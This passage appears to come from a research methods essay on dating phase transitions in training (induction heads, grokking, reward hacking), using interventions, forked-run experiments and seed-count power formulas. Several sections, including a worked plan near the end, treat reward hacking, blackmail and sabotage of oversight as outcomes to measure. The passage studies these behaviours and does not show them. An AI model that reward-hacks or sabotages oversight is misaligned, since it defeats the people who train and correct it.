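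If the heads themselves harmed the predictions, switching them off in a trained model should help. Aoyama and Wilcox tested this by computing 200 correlations between how strongly heads showed a given behaviour and how much removing them helped, across models, checkpoints, collections and types of head. None remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, and the GPT-2 and Pythia results tended to have opposite signs. Before that correction, one correlation of 0.7 fitted the hypothesis. It came from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model at 2 billion tokens, on one collection, where removing the heads with the strongest induction behaviour helped most.

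They then suppressed the heads throughout training in two-layer GPT-2 models, using the syntactic penalty from the BERT experiments and a similar penalty on copying repeated sequences. After 10 billion tokens, models with the syntactic penalty generally predicted reading times better than the normal model. The copying penalty had mixed results and made predictions worse on one collection at both strengths tested. In many of the penalized models, the predictions still got worse after the usual transition point, but by less.

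At 10 billion tokens, the normal and penalized models have had the same amount of training, so training length alone cannot explain the part of the decline that the penalty removed. The rest of the decline might come from longer training or from incomplete suppression, which Aoyama and Wilcox offer as a possible explanation.

The syntactic penalty may have improved the prediction of reading times just by making the model worse at predicting text. The penalty did worsen BERT's text prediction in general, and after the peak, better text prediction goes with worse prediction of reading times. Penalizing attention between unrelated words until the loss rises by the same amount would test this explanation. If the model then predicts reading times equally well, the syntactic heads have no special role.

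### Changing when induction heads can form

Induction heads normally depend on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the one before it. Olsson and colleagues removed this requirement with the *smeared key*. A token's key is the label that attention heads match when they search the text, and a smeared key mixes in the key of the preceding token, so the marking is built into the network. Barez and colleagues recount that smeared keys let one-layer models learn to use earlier text, which they otherwise never do, and made the transition come earlier in deeper models.

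This is better evidence than the coincidence in time that Olsson and colleagues first observed, because the improvement appeared or moved when they changed what induction heads require. But a smeared key gives every head information about the preceding token from the first training step, so it could also help a model use context in other ways. Comparing seeds can hardly settle this, because ordinary runs form induction heads at nearly the same step.

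In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened more precisely. They trained two-layer transformers on short sequences containing two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a new query character of the same class as one of the two. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the network had to find the right one in the sequence itself. It first learned to pick one of the two labels present, which gave 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, induction heads formed and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

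*Clamping* sets chosen internal signals to fixed values at every training step while the rest of the network learns around them. In one experiment, researchers switched off all but one head in the second layer. Each head could learn the task alone, but later than the full network did, and the delay depended on which head was left. All these runs started from the same initial weights, so the initial weights cannot explain the differences in timing.

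Singh and colleagues then clamped parts of the mechanism to their finished form. They found three parts that have to develop together: marking each token with its predecessor, matching the query to the right mark, and copying the label to the output. With the first part supplied, the sudden change came after about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. When only the copying remained to be learned, the loss fell smoothly with no plateau.

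A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, and let the loss be ½(1 − abc)², which is zero when all three equal 1. The pull of training on a is then

bc × (1 − abc).

If all three start at 0.1, the pull is about 0.01. Clamping b and c at 1 raises it to 0.9, which is 90 times stronger. Each part is nearly useless until the others exist, so all three grow slowly at first and then speed one another up.

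With more classes of character, the network took longer to learn the matching, and with more labels it took longer to learn the copying. Either change delayed the whole transition. A researcher who wants to know how induction heads affect some other behaviour could delay them in each way separately. If both changes delay the other behaviour equally, the heads are a more likely cause than a side effect of one kind of training data. Singh and colleagues measured only performance on the task itself, so they did not test this.

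### Holding the weights of a grokking network

According to one theory of grokking, a network generalizes once its weights have shrunk enough. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by fixing the *norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They trained a small network without attention on addition modulo 59. Without intervention, it grokked when its norm had fallen to about 54.6. They then repeated the runs, but starting at a step between memorization and grokking, they rescaled all the weights after every update to keep the norm at a chosen value. Each rescaled run had the same initial weights, training examples and history up to that step as an untouched run.

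| Norm held at | Relative to normal grokking norm | Median onset (step) |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks grokked at every norm, so no particular value is necessary. But holding the norm higher delayed the onset up to 19-fold. Over most of the range, the onset time is proportional to

exp(7.5 × relative norm),

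so raising the norm by 15% of its normal grokking value makes the onset about three times later. An eightfold change in the learning rate had a much smaller effect, about twofold for the highest norm. Holding the norm low worked no better than ordinary strong weight decay, but weight decay cannot reproduce the long delays, since it only makes weights smaller.

An earlier experiment by the same team seemed to show that the weight norm must shrink for a network to grok. In their first-passage study, Truong and colleagues froze the norm of three networks at the end of memorization and switched off weight decay in three others. None of these six networks grokked, but all three untouched networks did. If the treatments made no difference, this split would happen one time in 84.

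The newer results suggest that these six runs should count as censored. With the norm held at 71.0, no network grokked in the first 20,000 steps, and the team at first concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. By step 30,000, most had grokked. The frozen networks had a norm about twice the value at which networks in that study normally grokked, well outside the range of the newer experiment, so their delay could have been very long.

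Deliberately changing the norm has an enormous effect on the delay, yet among ten runs that differed only in seed, the delay predicted from the norm at memorization was almost unrelated to the actual delay. The difference may lie in how long the norm stays high or low. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once, by between −30% and +30%, and then let training continue, the onset stayed within about 15% of normal because the network soon returned to its usual norm. A run that happens to end memorization with large weights may return to its usual norm in the same way.

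A lasting difference in norm could still affect the onset. According to the formula, holding the norm 1% higher delays the onset by about 8%, which happens to equal the median spread that Kataria found between seeds. The two studies used different networks, and ordinary training never holds the norm constant, so this shows only that small lasting differences would be enough to produce a spread of that size.

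In a transformer with layer normalization, holding the norm of any one group of weights fixed delayed grokking by at most a factor of two. Without layer normalization, the onset of grokking in the same kind of transformer was even more sensitive to the norm than in the network without attention. Most modern language models use some form of normalization, so controlling the norm may be a poor way to move their transitions.

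### What else an intervention changes

A method that changes when a transition starts can also directly affect the behaviour under study. If a researcher delays grokking by keeping the weight norm high and then finds that the delayed networks are overconfident, the cause may be their large weights rather than the delay.

The side effects can outlast the intervention. By step 300,000, BERT models trained with the brief penalty had the same loss as normal models, but their predictions still differed from those of normal models more than the predictions of two normal seeds differed from each other. Chen and colleagues found this difference in the probabilities the models assign to words, and nobody knows which other behaviours it affects. If such models were also less biased, the cause might be the 3,000 steps of penalty rather than an earlier onset.

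Changing the order of the training data can move the transition without the penalty or the clamp. In the modular arithmetic experiment of *The Order Is The Message* (2026), two models had the same data and settings, but one trained on the examples in a special fixed order and the other in random order. The fixed-order model began to generalize in the first epoch, while the random-order model had not done so after 5,000. The special order also removes the memorization phase, so the two models differ in the phases they went through as well as in when they began to generalize.

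Comparisons between seeds leave the training recipe unchanged, but researchers don't control which runs change early, so a hidden trait of those runs could explain the result. If both approaches give the same answer, that answer is wrong only if the hidden trait and a side effect of the intervention happen to produce the same error. If the answers differ, researchers can look for the side effect by applying an equally strong intervention that doesn't move the onset. For BERT, this could be a penalty on attention between unrelated words.

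### Copying a run just before its onset

Researchers can combine the two approaches by starting from a single run. Barez and colleagues describe the general method as a *forked-run experiment*, in which several continuations start from one checkpoint and differ in a single factor. To study a transition, the researcher would:

1. Train a run through its transition and date the onset.
2. Return to a checkpoint just before the onset and make copies, including the optimizer's stored averages and the position in the learning-rate schedule.
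3. Give each copy a new data order, or choose half of the copies at random and briefly hold back the transition in those.
4. Date the onset in every copy and compare behaviour at equal steps.
5. Repeat with other seeds, since copies of one run show only how that run would have continued.

All copies share their initial weights and everything they learned before the copying step, so a trait that was already present, such as a general tendency to learn anything rewarded quickly, cannot explain why one copy changes before another.

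Suppose a run's phase transition starts at step 2,000, and a researcher makes twenty copies of the run at step 1,900. Ten continue normally, and ten get a short penalty that delays the transition to step 2,400 on average. At step 3,000, the misconduct rate is 30% in the normal copies and 24% in the delayed ones. Both groups have trained for the same number of steps, so the 6-point difference comes from the penalty, either directly or through the later transition. If an equally strong penalty on something unrelated lowers misconduct by 1 point without moving the transition, about 5 points can be attributed to the delay.

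The researcher can also compare the groups at equal times since onset, at step 3,000 for the normal copies and step 3,400 for the delayed ones. In runs that differ by seed, this comparison mixes the effect of extra training with the effect of any trait that makes some runs late. Here, the delayed copies were chosen at random, so apart from side effects of the penalty, any difference between the groups comes from the extra 400 steps.

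Changing the data order requires no penalty, but the onset times then vary by chance. If one order happens to contain text that encourages both the ability and the misconduct, the two will still appear together. Using many copies per run would average out such coincidences only if the coincidences were unrelated to the onset, so the delayed version is the stronger test.

The choice of checkpoint affects how far the copies spread. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) copied a small language model at several steps and gave the copies tiny changes. The response at step 2,000 was about seven times as large as at step 4,000. At the most sensitive checkpoint, the next updates of the changed and unchanged copies differed by almost the full size of an update. Tiny changes to the optimizer's stored averages had a similar effect to changes in the weights, so a copy needs to include both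 the weights and the averages. New data orders drove the copies further apart, but they also produced differences in loss of about 0.5, while the tiny changes produced differences of less than 0.06. More variation in the onset may therefore come with more variation in everything else.

Existing experiments use parts of this design. The pairs of runs that Ootani trained with different rounding were in effect copies made at step 0. The norm-holding experiment comes closest to the version with a delay, since its runs shared their whole history until a step between memorization and grokking. It measured when the networks grokked, but not how grokking then affected another behaviour. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) copied trained networks, gave the copies different starting situations for about 4.2 million simulated steps, and then trained them all under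 identical conditions for the same number of steps. This method can show whether a temporary difference has lasting effects, but it was not tied to the onset of a transition. None of these experiments copies a run just before its onset and then follows a separate behaviour at equal steps.

Reward hacking would be a good setting for this kind of experiment. The *SimHack* simulations suggest that luck in sampling answers strongly influences when a run begins to hack. A researcher could copy a run while hacks are still rare, let each copy sample its own answers, and test all the copies for blackmail and sabotage at the same training steps. The copies would have the same rewards, grader and problem order, but they could still discover different hacks.

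## How many seeds the comparison needs

Runs of the same recipe behave differently even when they make the transition at the same step. The number of seeds needed therefore depends on how large the transition's effect is compared with this variation. For effects that build up slowly, it also depends on how far apart the onset times are.

### Comparing runs at one step

Suppose a researcher trains n runs and compares their misconduct at a step where a share p of them has made the transition. If σ is the standard deviation of misconduct among runs in the same group, the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of

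σ / √(n p(1 − p)).

Two conventions turn this into a number of runs. At 5% significance, a transition with no effect produces a "significant" result only one time in twenty, so the estimate has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. At 80% power, a real effect of size Δ passes that mark four times in five. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all estimates would fall short by chance. Adding another 0.84 standard errors reduces that half to a fifth. The effect therefore has to be 2.8 standard errors, and since 2.8² is 7.84,

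n = 7.84 σ² / (Δ² p(1 − p)).

For an effect of one standard deviation (Δ = σ), the formula gives 32 runs when half of them have changed, 42 when a quarter have, and 88 when only a tenth have. The best step for the comparison is therefore close to the median onset. An effect half as large requires four times as many runs. The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs because it treats σ as known, and an exact calculation gives 34 instead of 32.

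The formula also assumes that σ describes a single cluster of results. When outcomes fall into two groups, as Zhao and colleagues found for addition, σ mostly measures the distance between the groups. If half the runs score 90% and the other half score 5%, σ is 42.5 points, and detecting a 20-point change in the average takes 142 runs. Comparing the share of successful runs is more natural in that case.

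### Effects that grow after the onset

An effect that builds up slowly has hardly begun at the median onset, so it is better to relate misconduct to onset time once every run has changed. If misconduct grows by b points per step after the onset, each step of delay lowers it by b points, and the number of runs needed is

n = 7.84 σ² / (b² × variance of onset times).

Comparing the early and late halves at the median step would take about six times as many runs, because the early half would be only 0.8 standard deviations past its onset on average.

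With the average onset held constant, the variance of onset times is proportional to the square of the CV, so if the CV falls from 40% to 8%, the researcher needs 25 times as many seeds. The table shows how many seeds each measured spread requires, assuming that a delay as long as the average onset time changes misconduct by one standard deviation.

| Transition | CV of onset time | Runs needed |
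|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, Deng and colleagues | 45% | 39 |
| Grokking, Ootani | 25% | 126 |
| Grokking, Truong and colleagues, first passage | 17% | 272 |
| Grokking, Truong and colleagues, norm separation | 12% | 545 |
| Induction heads, Aoyama and colleagues | 10% | 784 |
| Grokking, Kataria | 8% | 1,225 |

The figure for induction heads is probably far too low. They form so early that a delay equal to their average onset time is only about 1% of a Pythia run. If misconduct took ten times as long as that delay to change by one standard deviation, the comparison would need 78,400 runs.

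### What the existing collections can detect

Researchers who use public models can't choose the number of runs, but they can work out the smallest correlation between onset time and outcome that they could expect to detect. The usual method, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, converts a correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). The smallest detectable z is 2.8 times that. With ten runs, it is 2.8/√7, or 1.06, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.79.

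| Runs | Smallest detectable correlation | Share of variance explained | Collection of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | 93% | MultiBERTs with checkpoints |
| 10 | 0.79 | 62% | *PolyPythias*, one model size |
| 25 | 0.54 | 29% | All MultiBERTs |
| 40 | 0.43 | 19% | Addition runs of Hu and colleagues |

The third row is only theoretical, because just five of the 25 runs from Sellam and colleagues have the checkpoints needed to date a transition. With five runs, the comparison could detect a relationship only if onset time explained nearly all the variation in the outcome.

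Combining the five model sizes of *PolyPythias* would raise the number of runs to 50. That could be enough to detect a correlation of 0.44, if the correlation is the same at every size and runs of different sizes are independent even when they share a seed. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 would require 85 runs.

### Success rates and typical onset times

Small samples also give imprecise estimates of how often or how early runs change. Ootani calculates that a success rate from ten seeds is accurate to within roughly 15 to 30 percentage points, and treats smaller differences between recipes as noise. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 69% to 100% even for ten successes in ten runs, and 78% to 99% for 28 in 30.

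Ootani's experiments show that a few runs can be misleading. In one arithmetic task, none of three seeds grokked when trained on 20% of the problems, but three of ten did in a larger experiment. If the true rate is 30%, three seeds will all fail about one time in three. To distinguish a success rate of 50% from one of 80%, a researcher needs just under 40 runs of each recipe.

The median onset of reward hacking is also hard to estimate. Deng and colleagues repeatedly split the ten runs of each recipe in half and used the median of one half to predict the median of the other. The average error was 23.5%, and for one recipe it was 45%. Chance variation in both halves contributes to this error, so a five-run median is somewhat closer to the true median than to the median of another five runs. But if onset times are normally distributed with a CV of 45%, estimating the median to within 10% would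 still take about 120 runs.

To test whether one recipe produces earlier onsets than another, a researcher can use the log-rank test from survival analysis. At each onset, the test compares the recipe of the run that changed with the mix of recipes among the runs still unchanged. With equal numbers of runs per recipe, the number of transitions needed is

4 × 7.84 / (ln h)²,

where h is the ratio between the two hazard rates. Detecting a doubled rate takes 66 transitions across the two recipes. Censored runs don't count towards this number, so if only 60% of the runs change before training stops, the study needs 110 runs.

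How much a doubled rate advances the onset depends on how onset times are distributed. If the chance of changing is the same at every step, doubling it halves the average onset time. If onset times instead follow a Weibull distribution (a common model of waiting times) with a CV of 12%, doubling the rate brings the onset forward by only about 7%.

### Why more checkpoints do not replace more runs

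Each *PolyPythias* run has 154 checkpoints, so ten runs provide 1,540 measurements, but the sample size for this comparison is still ten. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a simulated network that handles a million packets in one run. The packets all share one network layout and one seed, so treating them as a million independent observations makes the standard error far too small. Statisticians call this mistake *pseudoreplication*. The paper recommends reducing each run to one number before any test and using at least ten seeds, preferably 30.

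Repeated measurement reduces only the noise in the test. Suppose the true misconduct rates of runs in the same group have a standard deviation of 8 points, and a test of 100 conversations adds noise of 5 points. The variance is then

8² + 5²/m,

where m is the number of independent tests per run. Detecting an 8-point effect takes 44 runs with one test each, and 32 runs even with an unlimited number of tests.

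Neighbouring checkpoints are also too similar to count as independent tests. If chance fluctuations at neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation decays exponentially with distance, 100 checkpoints carry about as much information about the run's average as five independent ones. Saving twice as many checkpoints over the same period adds almost no information, because the correlation between neighbours rises to 0.95.

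An extra measurement before the onset can reduce the number of runs needed, though. Subtracting a run's earlier misconduct from its later misconduct multiplies the variance by 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two. If r is 0.7, detecting a one-standard-deviation effect takes 19 runs instead of 32. If r is 0.3, it takes 44, because the subtraction adds more noise than it removes.

Before training more seeds, a researcher should find out how much of the variation between runs is real. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times at each of several lengths. After 64 passes through the data, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but almost all of that variation came from the limited number of test images. Runs that did unusually well on one half of the test set did hardly better than average on the other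 half. Jordan estimated that the variance would be about 20 times smaller with unlimited test images.

After only four passes, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, while independent errors on the test images would have produced 0.22. Real differences between runs also remained when the test images came from a different source than the training images. Studies of transitions often combine both conditions, testing partly trained models on unfamiliar situations, so a larger test is unlikely to be enough. An easy check, using Jordan's method, is to split the test conversations in half and see whether runs that behave badly on one half also behave badly on the other.

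### The cost of coarse dates

If a run's onset falls between two checkpoints, the date is uncertain by up to the gap between them. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* uses the midpoint, which is off by at most 500 steps when checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Errors of this kind blur the relationship between onset time and outcome. On average over possible positions of the checkpoints, they multiply the number of runs needed by about

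1 + gap² / (12 × variance of onset times).

If checkpoints are one standard deviation of the onset times apart, the comparison needs only 8% more runs, but a gap of two standard deviations requires a third more, and a gap of four requires more than twice as many. If all the onsets fall between the same two checkpoints, no number of runs is enough.

Even when a run saves many checkpoints, only a few need testing. The same study finds each onset by binary search, testing the middle checkpoint and then repeating the process in the half that must contain the change. This takes about eight tests per run instead of 154. The search assumes that a model keeps an ability once it gains it. The study checked this assumption for its own tasks, but it fails for some other transitions.

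Comparing runs at a single saved step avoids the problem of dating each transition, because the researcher can observe directly which runs have changed. But if noise in the test of the ability misclassifies 10% of the runs in each group, the apparent effect shrinks by a fifth and the study needs 56% more runs to detect it.

### Pairing by seed

Early and late runs of one recipe have different seeds, so there is no natural way to pair them. Pairing becomes possible when researchers train every seed under two conditions, for example once normally and once with a penalty that delays the transition. Whatever the seed contributes to both runs then cancels. The number of pairs needed is

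15.68 (1 − r) σ² / Δ²,

where r is the correlation between the two runs of a pair. For an effect of one standard deviation and a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives seven pairs. An exact calculation gives nine, or 18 runs, compared with 34 for unpaired runs.

The benefit of pairing depends on how similar the paired runs are. When Ootani trained 300 seeds with one thread and again with four, pairing narrowed the 95% interval for the difference in success rates from about ±7 points to ±4.6. Without pairing, the same precision would have taken more than twice as many seeds. In the comparison between processors, where the seed mattered less, pairing improved precision only as much as adding about 30% more seeds would have.

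Pairing can also reveal an effect that is hard to see when the two groups are compared as a whole. Sellam and colleagues continued training all 25 MultiBERTs on text with male and female pronouns swapped. They measured gender bias as the correlation between a model's associations of occupations with men or women and actual employment figures. This correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 in the original models and from 0.0 to 0.4 in the retrained ones. Despite this overlap, the bias fell in most individual models, by an average of 0.16 (p = 0.001).

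Krishnamachari recommends a related precaution called blocking. If training uses several machines, both conditions should run on each of them, in random order. Otherwise a difference between machines could look like an effect of the treatment.

### Uncertainty from seeds and from test questions

A study of training runs samples twice, since it uses some of the possible seeds and some of the possible test questions. Sellam and colleagues designed the *multi-bootstrap* to account for both:

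1. Draw as many seeds as the study has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw the test questions in the same way.
3. Recompute the result from the drawn seeds and questions.
4. Repeat many times (they used 1,000) and see how much the result varies.

Accounting for only one source of chance can make a result look much stronger than it is. In a second experiment, Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new models on the swapped text from the start, and these were slightly less biased than the retrained ones. Resampling only the seeds gave p = 0.005, and resampling only the 60 occupations gave p = 0.053. Resampling both gave p = 0.132, which is not good evidence of a difference.

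When a timing study resamples seeds, it should keep each seed's whole run together, including the onset time and every checkpoint, because checkpoints from the same run are not independent. The multi-bootstrap is less reliable with a collection as small as *PolyPythias*, because ten seeds may represent the range of possible runs poorly. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) advises against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. With five runs per group, its bootstrap test found a difference between identical algorithms about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. For small collections, the reassignment test that Roth and Sant'Anna describe is a better choice.

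### Pilot studies that are too small

All of these formulas require an estimate of σ, usually from a pilot study. In their tutorial for reinforcement learning, Colas and colleagues show how small samples can mislead. They ran the same algorithm on two sets of five seeds and found a significant difference between the sets (p = 0.031).

A small pilot also tends to underestimate the spread. With five runs, the estimated standard deviation is about 6% too low on average, but it can easily be 40% too low. In an example from Colas and colleagues, such an error leads a researcher to choose seven seeds per algorithm when the study needs 17. With seven, the study would miss the effect about half the time. They recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs and a final study larger than the formula requires.

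The pilot should also keep its censored runs. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports the spread of transition times only for settings where all three seeds succeeded within 50,000 steps. This omits the settings with the slowest runs, which may have the widest spread.

### Using every step at once

A comparison at one step ignores most of the data. Difference-in-differences can combine all the steps, but its precision is harder to predict. *Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Difference-in-Differences* (Schochet, 2021) derives power formulas for units that start treatment at different dates, such as schools that introduce a reform in different years. Each training run here corresponds to a school.

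Schochet compared the number of schools needed for a staggered design with the number needed when all treated schools start on the same date and a school's fluctuations in one year are unrelated to those in the next. Different start dates and correlated fluctuations together multiplied the number by 1.13 to 2.32, with an average of 2.05. A researcher who uses a formula for a single start date to plan a staggered comparison may therefore need about twice as many runs as the formula gives.

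The penalty was larger when one group had few measurements before its start date. For training runs, this means testing several checkpoints from before the first onset. Schochet's formulas also assume a set of untreated units for each start date, so a study in which every run eventually goes through the transition may need even more seeds.

Weaker assumptions about the trends can require a much larger sample. In one of Schochet's designs with eight dates, ordinary difference-in-differences needed 37 schools. A method that fits a separate trend to each group and extends it past the start date needed 297, because small errors in a fitted trend grow the further it is extended. A researcher who doubts parallel trends should therefore consider how many more seeds it would take to correct for different trends before choosing the number to run.

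### Cheaper seeds

Many models take too much compute to train a large number of times. Each MultiBERTs run took about 1,728 hours on Google's AI chips, so 40 runs would take about 69,000 hours. Deng and colleagues used about 49 GPU-hours per run for their 4-billion-parameter model and about 13 for their 0.6-billion-parameter model.

Training much smaller models on many seeds takes little compute. One of Ootani's runs took 67 seconds on an ordinary processor, so 300 would take less than six hours. But a model that only does arithmetic has no conduct to test, and its transitions may depend on chance in a different way from those of larger models. Small models are best suited to questions about timing itself, such as how much of the spread comes from the seed and how much from rounding.

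Partial reinitialization, which Zhao and colleagues used for 80 runs per data mixture, makes the comparison feasible for larger models. But the runs inherit most of their weights from one original model, so their onset times measure when a model recovers an ability rather than when it first acquires it.

Copying a run just before its onset avoids repeating the training that the copies share. Twenty copies made at step 1,900 and trained to step 3,000 take 23,900 steps, including the original run up to the copying point, while twenty separate runs would take 60,000. The shared history also reduces σ. Four copies from each of five runs would take somewhat more steps, but would show at least roughly whether the effect differs between seeds.

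### A worked plan

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether reward hacking makes a model more likely to sabotage oversight, and plans to train a 4-billion-parameter model with a recipe like those in *SimHack*. Except for the computing costs, the numbers that follow are invented. The researcher should first do a few trial runs to check that a model of this size sabotages oversight at all.

Before seeing any results, the researcher chooses the change in the sabotage rate between step 10 and the median onset as the outcome. Runs count as hacking if more than half their answers are hacks, and as unchanged if fewer than 5% are. The smallest effect worth detecting is 10 percentage points.

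In a pilot of 20 runs, the median onset of hacking is near step 100, and no run starts hacking before step 10. At step 100, nine runs are hacking, seven are unchanged and four are in between. Within the hacking and unchanged groups, the change in the sabotage rate has a standard deviation of 10 points.

This variance needs two corrections. The first allows for the small size of the pilot, which had only 16 runs in two groups. The researcher plans for a variance of 148, an upper limit calculated to fall below the true variance only one time in five. The second correction allows for using more conversations per test. At a sabotage rate near 20%, a test of 100 conversations has a noise variance of 16, so the change between two tests has a noise variance of 32. Using 400 conversations per test reduces that 32 to 8, which lowers the planned variance by 24, from 148 to 124.

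The shares of hacking and unchanged runs are 9/16 and 7/16, so the number of usable runs is

7.84 × 124 / (10² × 9/16 × 7/16) = 39.5.

Rounded up, the comparison needs 40 usable runs. Only four in five pilot runs were usable, so the final study needs 50 runs. These would take about 2,450 GPU-hours, on top of 980 for the pilot.

The 50 runs should use new seeds, because the researcher chose the comparison step by looking at the pilot. The number of runs should stay at 50, since adding seeds until the result becomes significant raises the false positive rate far above 5%. Also testing every run at step 0 would show whether the two groups were already changing differently before any run began to hack. Training past step 100 would show whether sabotage also rises in the late runs after their own onset.

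If the final estimate is close to zero, its 95% interval will extend about 7 points in each direction. That would rule out a 10-point effect but not a 5-point one. Detecting a 5-point effect with the same reliability would take 200 runs, or about 9,800 GPU-hours.
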